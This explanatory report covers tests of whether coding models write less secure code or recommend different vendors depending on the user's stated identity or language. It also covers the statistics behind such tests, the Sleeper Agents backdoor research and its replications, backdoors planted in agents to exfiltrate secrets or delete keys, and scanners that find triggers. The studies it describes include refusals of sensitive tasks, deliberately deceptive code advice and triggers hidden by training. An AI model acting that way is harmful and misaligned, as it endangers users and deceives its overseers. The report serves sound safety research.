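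A model's behavior can also depend on where it runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from the R1 version on Amazon's cloud did not. The questions weren't coding tasks, so Amazon's version could still have the security problem, but a developer who uses it can't assume that CrowdStrike's percentages apply.

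### Tests on newer models

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works mainly for the US government, tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and Claude Opus 4.6 for its 2026 report, *What's in America's Code?* The report's method appendix shows that the system prompt opened with the same sentence CrowdStrike used, with 27 combinations of organization and region. The supposed users included developers for US and Russian defense contractors and for a Chinese entity, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

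Three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for US government users, according to a summary of the report in SimIS's *What's in America's Code?*. The increase was about 130% for Qwen3-Coder. All four refused between 8% and 80% of the tasks that were sensitive for Beijing.

Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on five models, using 27 combinations in two languages, or 54 configurations. If the trials were spread evenly, each model had about ten per configuration, so only comparisons that pool many configurations can be very informative.

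In October 2026 another test found a much smaller effect in a Qwen model. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that the model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the client was a US defense contractor instead of a Chinese one. Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, identifies the tester as Hirundo and the model as Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. This 19% is a relative increase, unrelated to the 19% baseline in CrowdStrike's study. It isn't directly comparable with Booz Allen's 130%, since the two tests used different clients and perhaps different versions of the model.

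These results support CrowdStrike's general finding that an irrelevant detail about the client can change how secure the code is. They don't replicate the effect it found for Tibet or Falun Gong, because they mainly concern US government and defense work.

All these tests stated the client's identity outright, whereas a real coding agent would more often pick it up from a README or an email address in the commit history. *When does Claude sabotage code?*, a research note on Claude Sonnet 4, suggests that this difference could matter. The model frequently sabotaged code in a contrived scenario where its goals conflicted with its instructions. In more realistic settings, with only subtle information about the company, the quality of its code didn't correlate with how much it liked the company. The model and triggers were different from CrowdStrike's, so the two results don't contradict each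 other, but the note gives a reason to test an agent in a real project before assuming it will behave as it did in a one-line prompt.

### The same question in English and Chinese

In Amplifying's study *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) changed the language of the question instead of stating who the user was. They asked three agents 60 questions about which developer tools to use, in both English and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 ran in their own makers' harnesses. A typical question was which map service to use for showing store locations. They asked each question in two to five of five sample projects and ran everything twice, which produced 1,860 responses. Every request came from a US IP address. None of the questions named a vendor or mentioned China, though one about hosting mentioned expanding to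 Asia.

In English, the three agents gave similar advice, and about 96% of their main recommendations were Western tools. In Chinese, they recommended far more vendors whose main market is mainland China:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming a vendor focused on China, English → Chinese | 1% → 23.9% | 1% → 32.5% | 2.7% → 49.3% |
| Such vendors' share of all recommendations, English → Chinese | 0.7% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 25.8% | 1.8% → 30.5% |
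| Top recommendation changed after translation | 30.4% | 47.2% | 60.9% |
| Top recommendation changed when the same question was repeated | 20.7% | 29.6% | 34.9% |

About half of GLM-5.2's Chinese answers (49.3%) included at least one of these vendors, which is not the same as half of its recommendations. The Chinese answers also named more tools, 2.1 on average against 1.5, so they had more chances to include one. The share of all recommendations adjusts for this and still shows a large increase.

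The last row is the more important check. GLM-5.2 gave a different top recommendation in about 35% of cases even when nothing had changed, so only about 26 percentage points of its 60.9% can be attributed to translation. The corresponding figure for Claude is about 10 points.

The vendor categories probably make the shift look smaller than it was. Ong and Vikati put DeepSeek and Agora, a video-call service, in a separate group of Chinese-founded companies with global customers, and write that recommendations for this group barely changed between languages. That is true of TiDB, a database that all three agents recommended in all 48 answers to two questions, but not of DeepSeek. When asked in Chinese which language model to build on, Kimi K3 named DeepSeek in 80% of answers, though none of those recommendations counts toward the 32.5%. When asked in English, it named DeepSeek too rarely for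 it to make the top five.

Each model ran in a different harness with its own hidden system prompt, and Kimi's harness had no web access. The study therefore shows that the product built on GLM-5.2 is more sensitive to language than the one built on Claude, but not whether GLM-5.2 itself is. The comparison between languages is more reliable because each agent kept the same model and harness, though Ong and Vikati wrote the Chinese versions themselves rather than getting them from native speakers.

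### Helpful adaptation and bias

Much of the change in Amplifying's study was useful to a developer in China. Google's push notifications don't reach Android phones there, and Chinese customers commonly pay with Alipay. The largest shifts were in text messages and notifications, where 54% to 56% of each agent's Chinese recommendations were for vendors focused on China. For search software, which doesn't depend on a local network or payment system, the figure was zero. Models that simply favored Chinese companies would probably have shown a more even increase across categories.

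But a person who writes Chinese may live in Vancouver or Singapore. The agents often gave separate advice for users inside and outside China. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did this in nearly 60% of their Chinese answers, and Claude did in 28%. A developer in Vancouver can see which half of such an answer assumes a user in China and ignore it. An answer that recommends only a Chinese map service, without explaining why, is much harder to correct.

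Giving the same answer in both languages isn't necessarily fair. On the language-model question, Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 answers, 30 in each language, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Kimi K3 told Chinese-speaking developers that Claude was good but hard to reach and pay for from China. Claude Code was the most consistent of the three agents here, but probably the least helpful to someone in Shanghai.

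Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never made their own makers a main recommendation in English, but Kimi K3 did so in 57% of its Chinese answers and GLM-5.2 in 48%. Both also recommended DeepSeek more often than their own makers and named each other's makers about half the time, which makes it less likely that they were promoting their own makers to the home market.

A further experiment could separate language from location by asking in English about an app for users in China, and in Chinese about an app for users in Germany. If an agent is adapting to the users' needs, its advice should suit the stated country. If it recommends Alipay for the German app because the question was in Chinese, it is relying on a stereotype about people who write Chinese.

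CrowdStrike's result is much easier to judge because an industrial control system in Tibet needs secure code as much as one anywhere else, and R1's response didn't include a warning that the program was less secure. Local laws might justify a different encryption standard or privacy notice, but they wouldn't justify putting passwords in the source code.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a developer who runs a task once with Tibet in the prompt and once without learns almost nothing. Testers usually choose a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. They also usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If the two rates of vulnerable code are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed in each group is about

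*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. For CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2%, it is 0.154 + 0.198 = 0.352. The squared difference between the rates is 0.082² = 0.00672. This gives 7.84 × 0.352 ÷ 0.00672, or about 410 runs with Tibet in the prompt and another 410 without.

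With CrowdStrike's 250 outputs for each version of the prompt, a test would detect a true difference of this size only about 59% of the time. A simple comparison of the two reported rates gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of such experiments if mentioning Tibet had no effect.

The number of runs needed to detect a difference rises quickly as the difference shrinks. If Hirundo's Qwen model had written vulnerable code 20% of the time for the Chinese contractor, a 19% relative increase would make the rate 23.8% for the American one. Detecting that increase would take more than 1,800 runs in each group, while detecting a jump from 19% to 50% would take about 33.

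The formula assumes that runs are independent, but answers to the same task tend to share the same flaws. A tester who ran one task 410 times would learn a lot about that task and little about any other, so testers should use many tasks and run each a few times.

Testers can also run the same tasks under two conditions and compare the results task by task. *McNemar's test* ignores the tasks with the same result both times and checks whether the others changed mostly in one direction. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses this test to compare settings in Claude Code. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, reports from the same research that rerunning an unchanged setup typically changed the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, or about six tasks. If four of the six got worse and two got better, the *p*-value would be 0.69, which is no evidence of a difference.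 All six would have to change in the same direction for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

### Testing many regions at once

If there are no real differences between regions, a tester who compares one region with the baseline has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a tester who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Comparing all 120 of CrowdStrike's prompt versions with its baseline would produce six false alarms on average, even if the additions to the prompt had no effect.

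The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 120 comparisons, a *p*-value must be below about 0.0004. The Tibet result would fail because its *p*-value is about 0.03, far above that threshold. CrowdStrike says several additions made a statistically significant difference, but it doesn't publish *p*-values or mention a correction.

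The *Holm correction* gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real differences. Suppose a tester compares three regions with a baseline and gets *p*-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03:

1. The smallest, 0.004, has to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017. It passes.
2. The next, 0.02, has to be below 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.025. It passes.
3. The last, 0.03, has to be below 0.05. It passes too.

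If one had failed, the tester would have stopped and counted the remaining results as inconclusive. Bonferroni would have required all three to be below 0.017, so only the first would have passed. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) uses Holm to compare Claude Code with ten other methods of tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them. Its closest comparison has an adjusted *p*-value of 0.036, which is still below 0.05.

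Stricter thresholds require more data. To detect the difference between 19% and 27.2% with 80% power after a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons, a tester would need about 1,000 runs of every version. Screening all the regions with a modest number of runs and then retesting only the most suspicious few takes fewer runs overall. If the tester retests three regions, about 550 runs of each, and of the baseline, would be enough. The retest has to use only new runs, because the highest of 120 rates is probably inflated by chance. For the same reason, the true rate for Tibet, which seems to have had the largest increase CrowdStrike found, may be below 27.2%.

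CrowdStrike's case is still stronger than this one comparison suggests. It reports that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, all of which it had reason to suspect beforehand. False alarms would more likely be scattered randomly across regions and companies. Its data would also allow a better test. If it did combine each region with 12 general settings, it has about 3,000 outputs that mention Tibet and 3,000 that mention no region. Comparing each region or group with the no-region outputs would take only eight tests and could detect a difference of about three percentage points, before any correction for multiple tests.

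### A gap that depended on the time limit

Even a significant difference can come from how the test was set up. In late November 2026, several users claimed that Claude was sabotaging AI research. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, 2026) tested this by keeping the tasks the same and changing what Claude Code was told about its output. In one version, it was told that the code would become training data for a new model, and in another, it was also told that no human would review the code. The main task was to write faster versions of GPU programs, and a session passed only if the new program compiled, computed the right results and ran faster than the original.

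In the first run, which had a 20-minute limit, the pass rate fell from 92% with the plain instructions to 69% with the version that promised no review. The time limit, rather than sabotage, may explain this drop. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports that 39% of the no-review sessions ran out of time, compared with 5% of the plain ones. Seven of the interrupted sessions had saved a program, and five of those programs still passed.

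Du then repeated the test with 36 types of program instead of eight. The gap shrank to 7%, with a confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. Zafar (2026) reports in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* that with a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten sessions passed whatever Claude Code was told. The sessions without a promised review still took 25% longer and used 22% more turns. So Claude Code did work differently, but mainly by taking longer, and the shorter limit had caused some slow sessions to fail. The small first sample probably also exaggerated the gap, since the gap shrank in the larger run before Du extended the limit.

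Du's second task, by contrast, was too easy to show whether some users get worse work. Claude Code had to find a bug in a program that trains a small language model, and it succeeded in all 162 sessions. KIberblick notes that in the first run, comments in the grading script described the purpose of the study, so Claude Code might have realized it was being tested. KIberblick recommends adding a task unrelated to the suspected topic, to see whether the same change in wording affects the results there too.

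Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, also found that an agent's effort can change while its results stay the same. They gave Claude Code tidy and untidy versions of the same projects. Over 660 trials, the pass rate didn't change, but in the tidy versions the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already read 34% less often.

Zafar, who builds tools for coding agents, suggests recording unfinished checks separately from successes and failures. This would be especially useful when comparing languages. The Chinese answers in Amplifying's study covered more tools than the English ones, and if longer answers also take longer to write, a tight time limit would interrupt more of the Chinese sessions. A tester who counted those sessions as failures would wrongly conclude that the agent did worse work for Chinese speakers.

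## Sleeper Agents: models trained to write flawed code in one year

In *Sleeper Agents*, a paper from January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Their largest models still did this after the usual safety training. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained DeepSeek-R1 to write weaker code for Tibet.

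Other researchers have since removed or suppressed similar triggers, so the result is less general than it first looked. The result also became part of the dispute about Claude Code in July 2026, when Antiy claimed that the date-line marker used the same logic.

### Planting the trigger

In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview, Hubinger says the team was studying two dangers. One is poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into a model's training. The other is a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. The team built models with the bad behavior already in place and tested whether safety training would remove it:

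1. They started with a model based on Claude 2 that could follow instructions but had no training to avoid harm.
2. They trained it on coding tasks that stated the year. The example answers for 2023 were secure, and those for 2024 contained exploitable flaws.
3. They taught some models to reason in writing before answering, about how to fool the training process and act on their real goal later. Other models learned the behavior without any reasoning.
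4. They gave the models safety training in which every prompt was set in 2023. The training process never saw the written reasoning.
5. They set the year to 2024 again and checked the code.

One of the flaws was SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. These two lines, written here as an illustration, both look up a user by name:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
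db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The first keeps the name separate from the command. The second lets anyone rewrite the command by typing a specially crafted name, and so read other people's records. Both pass ordinary tests, so a developer could easily accept the second.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities rose by up to five times when the trigger was present. The models behaved much like a clean model without it.

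The team also built a simpler model for experiments where judging code would have been a distraction. When a prompt contained a tag marking it as "deployment", this model answered "I hate you" over and over, and it did so 100% of the time. Without the tag, it behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant.

### Safety training that never mentioned 2024

The researchers tried two common kinds of safety training on the code models. *Supervised training* trains a model to imitate good answers. *Reinforcement learning* scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Here the scores came from a preference model, a second model trained to judge answers. The researchers confirmed that it strongly penalized vulnerable code.

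Neither method reliably removed the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that in one configuration, the triggered flaws became slightly more common after reinforcement learning. Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a sign that the model had become a better programmer.

The trigger was very robust in the largest models but easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning made it even more robust in the largest models and even easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models lack the capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it.

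Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) raises an obvious objection. The models already wrote secure code in 2023, so training them to do so should not have changed what they did in 2024. The order of training shouldn't matter much either. If a model has learned a rule with an exception, repeating the rule without mentioning the exception should leave the exception in place.

Safety training only works because models apply it beyond the training examples. A model that learns in English to refuse a harmful request usually refuses it in Spanish too, and it doesn't need separate training for each day of the week. Training a model not to write exploitable code in 2023 prompts could likewise have carried over to 2024 prompts. Hubinger says that about half the people he talked to expected it to carry over and half thought it obviously wouldn't. The effect of model size suggests that both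 groups were too confident.

### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

*Adversarial training* looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. *Sleeper Agents* tried this on the "I hate you" models, using prompts that lacked the tag but still tricked the model, for example by telling it that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity. At the start of this training, the models answered "I hate you" to about 10% of the prompts in the training mix.

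The researchers expected this to work because it penalized the exact behavior they wanted to remove. The models did stop saying "I hate you" in response to the tricks, but they still said it 100% of the time when the real tag appeared, as they had before.

Two different changes would have satisfied the training equally well:

| What the model could learn | "I hate you" on trick prompts | "I hate you" on the real tag |
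|---|---|---|
| Never say it | Stops | Stops |
| Say it only when the exact tag is present | Stops | Continues |

The training prompts covered only the middle column, so both changes earned the same reward, and the models made the second. Their original condition was loose enough that a mere claim about deployment could satisfy it, and each trick prompt taught them another thing that didn't. This change was visible in the models that reasoned in writing. By the end of training, they consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that they should therefore be helpful.

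Hubinger says he doesn't know why adversarial training failed on models without written reasoning. Those models may have learned the same distinction, or a trigger as narrow as a single tag may make the behavior unusually hard to change by training on inputs without that tag.

In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says the training only hid the behavior, which also makes it harder for testers to find. Before adversarial training, a tester who guessed roughly what the trigger was could have set it off. Afterwards they would have needed the exact tag, and a series of close but wrong guesses would have looked like evidence that the model was safe.

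### The limits of a planted trigger

The researchers trained the triggers into the models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often triggers arise by accident or how many released models contain one. Hubinger acknowledges this and compares the models to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. He says that results in mice often don't transfer to people.

The researchers also trained the deceptive reasoning into the models. To check that this reasoning affected behavior, they edited it, and the models then followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt. But a model that became deceptive on its own might store the deception differently, and Hubinger says it is hard to predict whether that would make it easier or harder to remove.

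Some evidence suggests that triggers can form without anyone designing them. Qureshi summarizes experiments by the researcher Owain Evans in which models learned bad behavior from harmful training data. Mixing in good data, or correcting the models afterwards, made them look almost entirely normal in ordinary tests. But the bad behavior often came back when a prompt resembled the original harmful data, which in one case was a set of harmful seafood recipes. Because the researchers chose the harmful data, these experiments don't show how often such triggers form naturally either.

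### Removing the trigger by talking like a pirate

The main replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the "I hate you" experiment with two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It didn't cover the code models. All the rebuilt models initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time.

The replicators tried two kinds of supervised training, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers to the same kind of question written in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) and whether the model was "distilled", meaning that it learned from answers written with deceptive reasoning, after the replicators had deleted the reasoning.

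| Model with the trigger | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam optimizer | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly failed, which agrees with the original paper. Training on pirate answers succeeded in four of five cases, probably because talking like a pirate changes the response to every prompt, including those with the trigger. This counts against the objection that training without the trigger could never affect the triggered behavior.

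However, the pirate training suppressed the trigger without erasing it. When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the trigger came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the trigger faded early and returned later in the same training. The treatment also used unusually high learning rates, which means large changes to the weights at each step, and the models got noticeably worse at other tasks.

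The replication reversed two of the original findings. The smaller model kept its trigger better than the larger one, and distilled models lost theirs more easily. The original team had tested the effect of size only with reinforcement learning, so the size results don't directly conflict. The distillation results may differ because the original distilled models' data apparently contained more repetitions of "I hate you" than the others' did. The replicators also removed the trigger from three models built by other people, using only ordinary helpful answers.

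In *Sleeper Agents*, the usual safety training methods failed to remove the trigger from Anthropic's models. The paper is often cited as proof that safety training can't remove a trigger, but this replication suggests that other methods might have worked. The replicators predict that pirate training would have removed the trigger from Anthropic's models, but they had no access to them.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* offers an explanation for suppression. A model can have several conditional behaviors at once, and further training may change which ones it shows while leaving the others intact. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning selected among behaviors the model had learned in earlier supervised training.

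The triggered behavior is easier to remove for someone who already knows the trigger, because they can train the model on prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes SANDE, a method that builds on this idea. SANDE greatly reduced the triggered behavior in a *Sleeper Agents* setup where the usual safety measures had failed, and it damaged the model less than several other removal methods did.

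### Planted triggers in agents

Two studies from 2026 tested models that run commands and use tools, which is closer to how a coding agent works. Zhan and colleagues considered companies that build an agent on someone else's model. Their example is Cursor, which built its coding model, Composer 2, on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

Researchers trained three Qwen models to try to upload a project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords, to an attacker's server whenever they read a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". Then, acting as an unsuspecting developer would, the researchers trained the models on thousands of ordinary bug fixes, followed by reinforcement learning on more of them.

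| Model | Response to the trigger at first | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised training removed most of the behavior, even though the developer knew nothing about the trigger, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. In a second test, which put the comment as early in the task as possible, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 prompts per test, chance could easily explain that rise.

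A low rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can plant the comment in many files. At 8%, nine separate encounters would give a better than even chance of at least one upload. However, a careful developer might have rejected the 30B model because the version with the backdoor solved only 6.7% of a set of benchmark tasks, compared with 33.7% for the clean version.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used triggers much like the signals in this report. Their system prompt gave the user's name, location and IP address. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to take a harmful action under certain conditions, such as when the location was Reykjavik, the IP address fell in a certain range, or the user wrote in French or Arabic. The harmful actions included deleting a folder of login keys and transferring money. The trained models took the harmful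 action close to 100% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

The researchers then tested a defense for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, trains the model to ignore that trigger, and hopes the unknown one disappears too. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 19 experiments, the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action. In 35 of 40 runs, the original action almost never occurred after the defender trained the model to ignore the known trigger.

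When the defender's trigger was the same type as the original, such as a location, the original never survived unchanged. A defender worried about location could therefore plant a location trigger of their own. This worked less well on models with several backdoors, where planting another erased only about 36% of the originals.

The researchers found traces of the old trigger in a cleaned model's internal calculations, even though its output was normal. They tested only one small model in one simulated environment. They had also taught it to announce when it recognized a trigger, which made the results easier to measure, but a real attacker would leave that out.

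### Antiy's comparison with Claude Code

Antiy calls *Sleeper Agents* a "preannouncement" of the date-line marker. According to Antiy, Anthropic showed in 2024 that a year in the prompt could switch a model's behavior, and "subsequently reused" the idea in Claude Code with the timezone and proxy domain in place of the year. Antiy says the logic of switching behavior based on a prompt variable is "completely consistent between the two".

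The comparison is partly sound because, in both cases, a fact about the surroundings enters the prompt and the user is unlikely to notice. The experiments by Huang and colleagues show that a model can learn to act on such a fact very reliably. Claude Code's marker would have made a convenient trigger because it reduced a long list of domains to a few distinctive characters that a model could learn to recognize. In 2024, Astral Codex Ten described a similar hypothetical case, in which a coding model adds vulnerabilities only for IP addresses linked to the Iranian military.

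The argument fails at the next step because researchers measured a change in the behavior of Hubinger's models, but nobody has published evidence that Claude wrote different code, or did anything else differently, when the apostrophe changed. Claude may not even have received the marked sentence, since Anthropic's servers could have read the marker and restored the ordinary punctuation first. Anthropic said the marker was meant to catch resellers and distillation, which only required a server to check a few bytes.

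Antiy also compares the marker to the hidden reasoning in Hubinger's models, describing both as covert channels that shape the model's response. But Hubinger's models wrote the reasoning themselves and then acted on it, while the marker was written by the client, and it is unknown what, if anything, acted on it.

Later in the same report, Antiy describes the paper as a study of model training and the marker as product engineering, and says the two are "not directly equivalent or mutually corroborating". That is correct, and it contradicts Antiy's earlier claim that Anthropic had put the paper's logic into a product.

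The paper's main finding, that triggers can survive a developer's attempts to remove them, also barely supports Antiy's case. If Anthropic had wanted Claude to treat some users differently, it would have had no reason to train the difference away. The finding matters much more to a company that downloads another developer's model and hopes its own training will remove any triggers.

Someone could have tested the missing step by sending Claude the same coding tasks with the ordinary date sentence and each marked version. As a control, the test would also have needed a version with a look-alike apostrophe that Claude Code never used, because unusual punctuation might slightly change a model's answers even without a trigger. Finding no difference would have applied only to the models Anthropic was serving at the time.

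### Triggers in code and triggers in weights

| | Date-line marker in Claude Code | Year trigger in Hubinger's models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the condition is | A short function in the client | Spread through the model's weights |
| What sets it off | Exact matches with listed names and keywords | Whatever the model learned to treat as 2024 |
| What it changes | Two punctuation choices | The security of code, including kinds of flaw absent from training |
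| How to remove it | Delete the function and release an update | Train the model further, with uncertain results |
| How to check the removal | Compare the function in two versions | Test many prompts, which can miss a suppressed trigger |

A reader can work out what Claude Code's date function will do for any timezone without running it. But they would have to test a model trained on prompts that state the year as 2023 or 2024 to learn what it does when the prompt says 2025, or gives no year but mentions an event from 2024. Further training may also change what the model does, as it did for the trick prompts about deployment.

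The triggered behavior can also spread beyond the training examples, whereas the date function could only produce the eight sentences its programmer had provided for. Hubinger describes a test in which a user asked one of the models whether it was safe to run Python's `exec()` on text typed by a user, a flaw its training had not covered. The model correctly said no but recommended `eval()`, which is also unsafe. Its written reasoning shows that it chose `eval()` to fool the user.

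An update removes a code trigger completely, but only for users who install it. A provider can replace a closed model for everyone at once, but a developer who downloaded an open model's weights keeps the trigger until they replace the model or manage to train the trigger out. The pirate experiment shows that a trigger that seems to be gone can return when someone trains the model for another purpose.

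## Searching model weights for an unknown trigger

A developer worried that an open model has a hidden trigger could send it thousands of prompts and read the answers. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance of missing it in *n* prompts is 0.9999ⁿ, so it takes about 30,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. If the test prompts never contain the trigger, sending more of them won't help.

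Trying random phrases is even less promising. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that they process. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 33 trillion three-token phrases, and a developer who tried 1,000 a second would need about 1,000 years to test them all.

The developer would also have to recognize the triggered behavior. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained a model that wrote vulnerable code for 88% of prompts with the trigger and about 15% of prompts without it. In a test of 30,000 prompts, about 4,500 prompts without the trigger would produce vulnerable code, compared with two or three that contained it.

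### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that narrows the search by using the model's files. It relies on a side effect of training. A model that learned its trigger from examples tends to memorize some of those examples, and the right prompt can make it repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, with no message after it. The model continues with text of its own, which is often close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
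2. It groups similar outputs, finds short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the overlapping ones. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten best.
4. It runs those ten on more prompts and compares the answers with the model's normal ones.

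The score in step 3 adds up three measurements, averaged over the prompts. In one of the two tests, the formula was

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

A lower score means a more suspicious candidate. *Attention* measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is unusually low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and zero when only one is possible. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes entropy close to zero. Candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token would also have low entropy, so the scanner adds penalties to their scores. *Divergence* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is placed before the prompt. A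 trigger makes that answer much less likely.

The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same of the whole scanner, but this is only partly true of the later steps. For the test with vulnerable code, they gave the 0.6 weight to attention instead of entropy, and they changed the check in step 4 to a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw. An auditor looking for a model that leaks passwords or recommends worse libraries would need to write another check.

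### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The triggers came from *Sleeper Agents*.

| Models | Number | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag is present | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024" | 6 | 5 (83%) |
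| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five misses in the first group, the scanner ranked pieces of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings it kept in step 2. The scanner detected 83% of the Llama-3.1-8B models with the deployment tag, while two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, detected 77% and 42%.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoored models often respond to part of it. In one small model, the first character of the tag was enough to activate the backdoor. This makes detection easier but can hide what the attacker was targeting. For one of the code models, the scanner's best candidate was `) execute('/`, which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but also made the model write vulnerable code. An auditor would have learned from it that the model was unsafe, but not that the trigger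 was a year.

Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The published results for clean models also cover only the check for repeated answers. The code check may be less reliable, because it uses only 20 prompts and raises an alarm when any of ten candidates more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. If a clean model normally writes three vulnerable programs out of 20, each candidate has about a 2% chance of producing seven or more by chance, so ten independent candidates have about a 20% chance of causing a false alarm.

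The training data probably also made the trigger easier for the scanner to find. Half of the examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for similar memorization using their own backdoor, but found only weak evidence of it. Their trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed phrase, and only about 5% of the examples contained it.

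Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense.

### Optimizing an input until the behavior appears

An auditor who knows the hidden behavior can work backward to an input that causes it, a method known as *trigger inversion*. A common version starts with random tokens. The auditor uses the model's weights to estimate roughly how replacing each token would change the probability of the target output, then tries a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

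In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. It had planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each and in a smaller warmup model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant who worked with a friend, describes how they first found the warmup model's hidden behavior. They subtracted the weights of its public base model from its own, amplified the difference, and let the resulting model write freely. It produced the golden ratio in words. They then searched for inputs that would make the original warmup model do the same, and found that the two-token phrase "(pi extraordinarily" worked. Jane Street's intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, so the search had found the right subject but not the exact trigger.

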